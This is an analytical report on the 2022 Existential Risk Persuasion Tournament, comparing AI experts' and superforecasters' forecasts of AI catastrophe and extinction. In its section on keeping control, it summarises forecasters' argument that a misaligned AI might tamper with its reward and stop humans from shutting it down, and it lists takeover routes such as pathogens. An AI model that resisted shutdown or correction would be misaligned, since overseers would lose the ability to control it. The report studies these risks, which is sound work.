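# AI risk forecasts by AI experts, existential-risk experts and superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

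## The tournament's participant groups and their AI forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise, from June to October 2022. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%. Fifteen researchers who study threats to humanity in general gave the highest estimates.

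The project began in the summer of 2021, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to run it. Karger explained their motives in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal probabilities for various existential risks in his book *The Precipice*, and many people cited them. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to put such questions to a large group. Existing estimates for AI were also hard to compare, because their definitions of harm ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction. FRI therefore spent about six months writing definitions before the forecasting began.

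### What the participants forecast

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which is over 800 million people at today's population. It defined AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000. Participants gave a probability for each outcome by 2030, 2050 and 2100. These probabilities are cumulative, so the figure for 2100 includes any risk the forecaster saw before 2050.

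Both definitions are based on the number of deaths. An AI takeover that was permanent and worldwide but left most people alive would meet neither definition, though many writers on the subject would call it an existential catastrophe. Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he estimates a 10% chance of one from AI by 2120. As Hadshar pointed out in a summary of the AI results that she wrote with FRI, his definition is strictly broader and his end date later, so his 10% is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3% or 0.38%.

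Every participant had to answer the core questions about AI, nuclear war and the other large risks, whatever their specialism. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also gave each of them a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, and they could choose to answer more. One was about the cost of the largest AI training run, and another was about when an AI system would have written three New York Times bestsellers. The answers to the shorter-run questions become known early enough to score participants' accuracy. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the questions that have already been resolved.

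### Four stages and two kinds of reward

The tournament had four stages. Participants first recorded their forecasts alone, before they could see anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, mixing specialisms within the expert teams, and participants discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the two groups debated each other directly and revised again. In the last stage, each team reviewed the other teams' forecasts and updated its own if it learned something from them.

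At every stage, participants had to write down their reasons as well as their probabilities. They did so in comment threads, producing more than five million words by Karger's count. One participant who replied to FRI's announcement of the results remembered a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and another had wanted calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people had changed their minds by then, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

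FRI wanted participants to persuade each other and offered prize money for good rationales. The 2022 recruitment post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views "in the right direction". FRI aimed to reward arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which are harder to identify than arguments that merely changed them.

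Forecasters can easily be paid for accuracy when the outcome will be known soon. This doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because the wait is too long and no one would be alive to be paid if it happened. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) proposed supplementing the usual scores with measures of how well forecasters predict other forecasters' judgments. FRI used a method of this type, called reciprocal scoring, for all the XPT questions with dates later than 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, with higher scores for closer predictions.

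An invented example shows how the payment works. Ana thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and she guesses that the median forecast will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among experts. Ben thinks the chance is 0.01%, and he guesses medians of 0.05% and 0.5%. If the actual medians are 0.4% and 3%, Ana's guesses are off by 0.1 and 1 percentage points and Ben's by 0.35 and 2.5, so Ana gets the better score. Her own 10% forecast does not affect the score, although it is much further from both medians than Ben's 0.01% is.

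The hope behind the method is that anyone trying to predict a careful group's forecast has to work through the same evidence as the group. That seems plausible for forecasters who expect the others to reason well. But the score also rewards anyone who correctly anticipates a shared mistake, and it doesn't directly reward an accurate personal forecast. FRI describes the long-run forecasts as "incentivized", but the word means something weaker here than it does for a question about next year's election. The incentive gave people a reason to think hard about the subject and about each other, but it could not penalise anyone for being wrong about 2100.

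### Who the experts and superforecasters were

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Tetlock's earlier research had identified the superforecasters by their results over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election, where the price of gold would go, or whether a country would see protests. Those results don't directly measure their skill at forecasting AI or the year 2100.

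FRI found the experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, to university departments and to company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts, working independently, then sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and where they disagreed a third rater settled the matter after a group discussion. The same analysts who chose the participants also assigned them to fields:

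- 32 experts on AI
- 15 general existential-risk ("x-risk") experts, who study long-run threats to humanity as a whole
- 12 experts on biological risk
- 12 experts on nuclear risk
- 9 experts on climate

The 80 experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists from think tanks. Many had links to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

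Who FRI counts as a "domain expert" depends on the question. A specialist in nuclear weapons is a domain expert on nuclear war and a non-domain expert on AI. For the AI questions, the domain experts are the 32 people the analysts classed under AI, and the non-domain experts are the 33 specialists in biology, nuclear weapons and climate. The 15 general x-risk experts are a separate group. Separating them has a large effect on the results, because combining them with the AI specialists would give a more worried group of "AI experts" than the one FRI reported.

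Some of FRI's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum swap the two totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But Hadshar's table of results in these posts shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

### The AI forecasts

The table gives the median forecast for superforecasters and AI experts, meaning that half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one. One participant who is nearly certain of doom can distort an average but not a median. However, the median also hides a very wide spread of answers within each group.

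| Outcome | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the AI experts' was one in 5,000. For extinction by 2100, the medians were roughly one in 260 and one in 33. The general existential-risk experts gave higher probabilities of extinction than either group.

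FRI also surveyed members of the public, whom it recruited online and who did not go through the four stages. Their median forecast for AI extinction was 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are much closer to the AI experts' medians than to the superforecasters', but this is weak evidence because the public's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. When FRI asked the public about extinction from any cause, the median was 5% if the question asked for a percentage. It was less than one in ten million, about six orders of magnitude lower, if the question asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most of the experts already had considered views and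 superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is reasonable, but how much smaller the effect would be is a guess. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

### How large the gap is

How far apart the AI experts and the superforecasters were depends on whether one divides their medians or subtracts them.

| Outcome | Date | AI experts' median divided by superforecasters' | Difference in percentage points |
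|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI catastrophe | 2030 | 35 | 0.34 |
| AI catastrophe | 2050 | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| AI catastrophe | 2100 | 5.6 | 9.87 |
| AI extinction | 2030 | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI extinction | 2050 | 37 | 1.07 |
| AI extinction | 2100 | 7.9 | 2.62 |

The ratio shrinks as the date moves out, and the difference in points grows. On extinction the AI experts were 200 times as worried as the superforecasters about the period to 2030, yet the two medians for that date differ by only a fiftieth of a percentage point. By 2100 the ratio is down to about eight and the difference has grown to more than two and a half points. (Hadshar rounds the 2100 ratios to "around four" for catastrophe and "around 10" for extinction, which is rather loose; the medians in the same post give 5.6 and 7.9.)

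For someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, the difference in percentage points is usually more useful than the ratio, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The ratio is a better measure of how differently two groups see the world. Someone who puts the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in 5,000 have different pictures of what AI could do by then, even if both would call extinction very unlikely.

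The ratio falls over time largely because the superforecasters expected the danger to come later. Based on the medians, about 92% of the AI extinction risk they forecast by 2100 comes after 2050 (0.35 of 0.38 percentage points), compared with 63% for the AI experts (1.9 of 3 points). A comparison at 2030 therefore leaves out most of the risk the superforecasters foresaw.

Dividing a group's median forecast for AI extinction by its median for AI catastrophe, meaning the death of 10% of humanity within five years, gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought extinction was if a catastrophe occurred. The estimate is rough because the two medians can come from different people, and because a slow extinction might never kill 10% of humanity in any five years. For 2100, the result is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. The eightfold gap between their extinction forecasts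 therefore comes mostly from a 5.6-fold gap on catastrophe, multiplied by a further factor of 1.4. For 2030, the results are 1% and 6%. Over this shorter period, the superforecasters were far more doubtful both that a catastrophe would occur and that it would lead to extinction, and these two differences multiply to give the 200-fold gap on extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described AI as the topic on which experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, their disagreement about nuclear war was nearly as large. Nuclear experts put the risk of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. Both groups put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, which suggests that the experts were not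 simply inflating every small number. Karger drew the same conclusion, and noted that the historical record supplies a base rate for this risk.

The superforecasters rated AI as the largest single source of extinction risk by 2100, at 0.38%, about five times their figure for nuclear war. For a catastrophe, meaning the loss of a tenth of humanity, they gave nuclear weapons a higher probability (4%) than AI (2.13%).

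### The 6% and 3.9% figures

In the tournament's headline results, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. These figures cover all causes, and the expert medians include the project's experts from every field. The 6% is nevertheless often cited as the experts' estimate of extinction risk from AI. For that risk, the median AI expert gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

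The XPT figures of 6% and 1% for human extinction from every cause are easily mistaken for the forecasts of extinction caused by AI. Karger gave the right AI figures early in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris but later, speaking from memory, gave "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters" as the disagreement about AI extinction. The same two figures also appear in the answers to another question. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning roughly that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The medians were 6% for the 23 AI experts who answered and 1% for the superforecasters. Those forecasts assume AGI, so they are not the unconditional forecasts for AI either.

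The other stray figure, 3.9%, circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2023, just after FRI published its report, as the median AI expert's forecast for extinction by 2100. Its origin is unclear. FRI revised the report that August, but the revision cannot fully explain the difference. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes The Economist's July coverage, which already gave 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. FRI's later publications use 3%, which is the fifteenth of the 29 experts' answers when ranked by size.

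## Arguments for the higher and the lower estimates

FRI asked each team in the tournament to write a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for their forecasts. Hadshar collected the arguments about AI from all the teams. Most of them concern whether AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will exist by 2100, and whether it could kill people on the scale the definitions require. Forecasters also disagreed about whether people would keep control of such an AI.

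### How soon AI could become powerful enough

Forecasters with higher estimates pointed to rapid recent progress. One listed the language model PaLM, Minerva (for mathematics), AlphaCode (for programming) and Imagen (for pictures), and thought that most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered any of them very unlikely to exist by 2022. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without having been programmed to. If computing power grows at even a fraction of its past rate, far more capable systems could be built in the 78 years to 2100. Some forecasters also expected progress to accelerate. One guess was that 5 to 15 further orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, would produce AI that could contribute to AI research, after which each improvement would speed up the next.

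Forecasters with lower estimates replied that earlier predictions about AI had been wrong. One team cited Ray Kurzweil, a futurist whose bold claims about AGI had not come true, and another wanted to discount AI experts' predictions because they have tended towards extreme optimism. Several teams doubted that larger versions of existing systems would ever amount to AGI. They thought it would take at least one fundamental breakthrough, and that nobody can say when one will come. One team added that criminals and hostile states would slow the technology down by attacking AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data.

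Past overprediction is a good reason to distrust a confident date in the near future, but a weaker reason for a low forecast for 2100, because AGI expected in 2040 could arrive fifty years late and still come before 2100. The argument about breakthroughs also applies less to 2100, and AI progress since 2022 has weakened it. Both arguments support the superforecasters' very low figures for 2030 better than their figures for 2100.

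### Whether people would keep control

Many of the higher forecasts depended on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. One team's AI expert described how this could become dangerous. A capable enough system trained to obtain a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to modify the system or shut it down. The system could foresee this, and it could protect its reward only by stopping them.

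Some forecasters with lower estimates replied that AIs would have no ill intent towards humans. That does not answer the argument, because a system that single-mindedly pursues reward could harm people without being hostile to them. A better reply is that nobody has shown that real systems will pursue reward in this way.

Forecasters with higher estimates also doubted that people would get many chances to correct a misaligned system. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a very powerful AI might leave nobody able to try again. These forecasters also expected people to hand over important systems to AI gradually, for profit and convenience. One team expected militaries to hand over even nuclear forces, because they want to respond faster to a suspected attack.

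Other forecasters found this last example unconvincing. They argued that nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, so an AI's speed would bring no benefit and its errors would add a large risk. They expected governments to keep humans in charge of anything so dangerous, and to regulate AI once the danger became clear. They also pointed to the growth of AI safety research and to the possibility of using some AIs to check others. A forecaster on the higher side replied that safety research was falling behind, and cited a 2022 tournament on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Its participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one somewhat related to safety. The forecaster admitted that this was an isolated data point.

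The disagreement about regulation is largely about how quickly the danger would develop. Regulators can respond to a danger that grows gradually and causes small accidents first. They would have much less chance to respond if, as one team feared, developers could unexpectedly get AGI by making a model four times as large.

### Killing a tenth of humanity and killing nearly everyone

Forecasters proposed several ways an AI could cause mass death. It might design and release a pathogen, or cause a nuclear war after armed forces had built it into their planning. It might take control of supply chains, which had proved fragile during Covid. A few forecasters mentioned self-replicating nanobots, or technologies nobody has imagined yet. One team said a single careless developer could create such an AI.

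Forecasters with lower estimates replied that each of these is harder than it sounds. Creating a new pathogen requires a lot of laboratory work, and the AI might need help from the people it was going to kill. AI could also speed up the development of vaccines and other defences. People would resist, and an AI that tried to take over mines, chip factories and robot production would face the armed forces of several nuclear powers.

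These arguments apply both to extinction and to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but the most common argument against extinction, that an AI would find it hard to kill nearly everyone, applies much less to a catastrophe. The tournament counted an outcome as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived. If an AI killed 99.99% of the world's roughly eight billion people, about 800,000 would remain, 160 times that threshold. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who do not depend on the rest of civilisation at all. Another compared remote communities to raccoons, arguing that an AI would have no reason to exterminate them because they pose no threat to it.

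Living in a remote place protects people only from an AI that has to hunt them down. One team imagined an AI that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers. Either change would kill people in the Sahara as surely as people in cities. These scenarios are speculative, and the difficulty of reaching remote people seems a good reason to rate extinction as much less likely than catastrophe. But it can't explain much of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, because the AI experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 was already 5.6 times the superforecasters'.

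### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

If the groups disagreed mainly about when AGI would arrive, they should agree about the risk once they assume it has arrived. FRI's post-tournament survey, the source of the 6% and 1% medians that assume AGI by 2070, allows a rough test of this. Participants also made forecasts assuming "transformative AI" by 2070, which FRI defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. The survey included 78 superforecasters, with 21 AI experts answering the unconditional question and 23 answering the conditional ones.

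| Median forecast of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The first row differs from the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% because it includes only people who answered the later survey. When forecasters assume that AGI arrives, the superforecasters' figure rises by a factor of 4.4 and the AI experts' by a factor of 3, so the ratio between the two groups falls from 8.9 to 6. The gap between them grows from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Different views on when AGI will arrive therefore seem to explain a small part of the disagreement, most of which seems to be about what would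 happen afterwards.

The survey's wording makes even this conclusion uncertain. It asked only for the probability of "human extinction", without the tournament's 5,000-person threshold or a named cause. Its medians of 1% and 6% match the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes, which did not assume AGI, so the answers taken literally give no sign that AGI adds any risk. Most respondents probably took the question to be about AI. If some included other causes, that would have raised the superforecasters' low figure by a larger factor, and the ratio between the two medians for AI alone would be above 6.

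Oddly, the AI experts gave a lower risk figure for transformative AI than for AGI. A participant in a later study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gave a possible reason. If the economy has grown by 15% in a year, very powerful AI probably exists and humanity has survived at least a year of it, which is good news.

### The 2023 follow-up study

FRI ran that study in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides disagreed. It recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. In the tournament, they had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%, and their rationales had impressed FRI or other participants. To find the concerned participants, FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. This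 group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and FRI expected each of them to give a figure above 10%.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. They debated on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind.

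The main question was about existential catastrophe, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. This is broader than the tournament's definition of extinction, and FRI picked the participants because they disagreed, so their medians can't be compared directly with the tournament's.

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
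|---|---:|---:|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
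| At least one of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

After two months, the concerned group's median forecast was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. However, three of the six gave the policy response to AI risk as their reason, since governments and the public had begun to react after the release of GPT-4, so their revisions can't be attributed to the sceptics' arguments.

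If the argument that some people would always survive fully explained the disagreement, the two groups should have given similar answers to the question about 60% of humanity. The ratio between their estimates does fall, from about 170 to 32, so the argument matters, but a very large gap remains.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most cognitive work by 2100, but they differed by four centuries on when it would displace humans as the main force in the world. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute says it has yet to explain why the sceptics expect such a long gap between AI surpassing humans at cognitive work and displacing them.

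#### How much evidence by 2030 could help

FRI also asked participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their views about 2100. Participants and FRI came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

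In the pair with the median result on this question, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if the answer was yes and shrink to 19.2 if it was no. Their combined probability of a yes was about 22%, so the expected gap was roughly 21.7 points (Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, a reduction of about 5%). On either figure, the best evidence they could think of would close the gap by about one point on average. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned participant worrying less if the answer was no.

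A low forecast limits how much a forecaster can expect it to change. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that new evidence would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. So she can expect little change without being closed-minded. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if METR had answered yes, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

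#### The next thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in population because of misalignment, and very low human well-being caused by AI. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. This suggests that many sceptics expected serious harm from AI eventually. Several also said that even a 1% risk by 2100 was high. But because FRI extended the period and widened the outcomes in the same question, the answers don't show how much each change narrowed the gap, or that the groups agree about extinction.

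### Why general existential-risk experts were more worried than AI experts

In the tournament, the 15 general x-risk experts gave higher estimates for AI than the AI specialists did. The follow-up helps explain this difference only indirectly, because it compared people by their level of concern.

Existential-risk experts may have given higher estimates than AI experts because they had spent more time thinking about how AI could cause a disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, suggested that some of the AI experts might have been people who make robot arms and had barely encountered the arguments about extinction. This is plausible but conjecture. FRI's survey found that experts had spent much more time on existential risk than superforecasters had, but that result combines experts from every field.

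Prior commitment could produce the same pattern. People who already think extinction is likely have more reason to make a career of studying it, and many of their colleagues will share the view. The follow-up gives some support to the idea that peers influence forecasts. Among the questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, while the sceptics' median would not change. But the follow-up compares the concerned with the sceptical, so applying its results to the two kinds of expert is a guess.

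Technical knowledge might also lower the AI experts' estimates, if people who build AI systems see more of the systems' weaknesses. The concerned participants in 2023 included AI safety researchers, so people with technical knowledge can still give high estimates. It is hard to infer more from this group, because FRI had looked for people with high estimates.

There is better evidence for a difference in general outlook. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people's beliefs about the various risks in the tournament were correlated, and that this might reflect how fragile or resilient they think the world is. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will tend to give high estimates of AI risk even without special knowledge of AI. That would fit the general existential-risk experts well, though it does not explain how they came to that view.

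### Why debate changed so few minds

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) says the most puzzling scientific question is why the forecasters did not converge after months of debate, even though they had an incentive to persuade each other. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, partly blamed the format. In an account quoted by a reader under Hadshar's post, he wrote that the discussion was moderately productive for a couple of weeks and then dragged on for most of three months. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of them. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

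McCluskey also found that many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, and admitted he had been unprepared to make the case. His main success was with someone who found it mysterious how an AI could understand causality. He pointed this person to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. He guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

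The 2023 study avoided several of the faults he described. It dealt with a single subject, gave people many more hours on it and brought in stronger advocates for the concerned side. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the forecasts had hardly changed. This is moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had simply failed to understand each other. It is not conclusive, because FRI had chosen people with firm and opposite views, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

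Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted to see AI do something dangerous before they raised their estimates. The concerned participants started from the extinctions of other large mammals after humans arrived, and they gave theoretical arguments more weight. An argument with six plausible steps will therefore persuade someone who trusts such arguments but barely change the forecast of someone who thinks they usually fail at some step.

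Karger and colleagues found it easier to understand why forecasts moved so little if the participants were "boundedly rational", with limited time and attention, and looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs. This could be true of both groups, and the scoring of forecasts for 2100 did little to discourage it. Results on the shorter-term questions came too late for the debate and would probably not have settled it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall.

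## Whether forecasting accuracy favours one group

Anyone who uses the tournament's forecasts in a calculation has to decide how much weight to give each group. Rodriguez told Karger that Matt Clancy's estimates of the returns to scientific research were very different depending on whether he used the superforecasters' figures or the experts' (Rodriguez and Harris). The usual argument for preferring the superforecasters is that they have a record of accurate forecasts and most experts do not.

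### The superforecasters' record against experts

The record began with a four-year forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency serving US intelligence, launched in 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, who forecast geopolitical and economic questions. They called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. In the popular account, which *Asking Better Questions* (2023) repeats, Tetlock and Mellers won easily, even against intelligence analysts. If generalists can beat analysts in the analysts' own field, perhaps they can also beat AI experts at forecasting AI.

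Much of the 30% margin often cited over the analysts seems to come from the way the researchers combined the forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), found that people misinterpret this figure, which comes from a study by Goldstein and colleagues. The study compared the analysts' internal prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes, with the best of twenty methods for combining the volunteers' forecasts. That method gave more weight to volunteers with good records, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. When the volunteers used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

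The reviewers later acknowledged that the study also had no group made up only of superforecasters. Tim Oliver, a commenter on the review, said the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It is also unclear whether the analysts were experts on the questions they answered. Another commenter pointed out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

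The review found only one study, unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters won by about 3%. Technicalities and colleagues thought, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might bring significant returns in complex fields such as machine learning.

A record on short-run questions is also little help in judging forecasts of very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gives an event a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0009 and 0.00001, a difference of less than a thousandth. In an election, a forecaster who gave the winner 70% scores 0.09 and one who gave the winner 60% scores 0.16, a difference about 80 times as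 large. Someone could therefore build an excellent record without being any good at telling a 3% risk from a 0.38% one. Karger similarly points out that almost no events with a one-in-a-billion chance will happen, so nobody finds out which forecaster was right. He adds that both groups could be wrong in the same direction, so the true risk need not lie between their estimates.

Defenders of the superforecasters can reply that extinction caused by AI is partly a geopolitical question. A hostile AI would have to win some kind of struggle against humanity, and forecasting the result means judging how governments and armed forces would respond. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of that, which is a good reason not to defer automatically to AI experts. But superforecasters earned their record on events such as elections and protests, which, unlike a struggle with an AI,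 happen often enough to supply a base rate. Forecasters also need to judge what the AI could do, and technical knowledge should help with that.

Not all forecasters with good records give low estimates. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A commenter cited this figure under the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.38%. A takeover need not kill everyone, but the two estimates are consistent only if about one takeover in 66 would lead to extinction.

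### Predicting other forecasters

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, which rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would forecast. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and in both groups higher scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar compared the top-scoring fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Number of people | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
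|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 (29 on extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring fifth of AI experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

The top-scoring AI experts estimated a catastrophe risk one quarter as high as AI experts overall did, and their median estimate of extinction risk was lower than that of superforecasters overall. There is also some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring make more accurate short-range forecasts. If the same were true of long-range forecasts, the lower estimates would deserve more weight.

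But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another's forecasts. The two groups predicted the experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Hadshar acknowledges that this familiarity, rather than greater general accuracy, could explain their scores.

The link between high scores and low estimates could also arise because people assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. If one AI expert puts the risk of extinction at 20% and guesses that the experts' median is 10%, a colleague who puts the risk at 2% and guesses a median of 2% will score better, because the actual median was 3%. This would be true even if the real risk were 20%, because the score measures how well people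 predict opinions rather than events.

The result for AI experts also depends on only five people, so its median is one person's answer.

### The questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of these concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

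| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

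Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On average, the experts gave the actual results 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than either group expected and this raised all four. If they amount to a single surprise, they were between 2 and 4 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities (2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7) gives about 65, but that figure would hold only if the results were independent.

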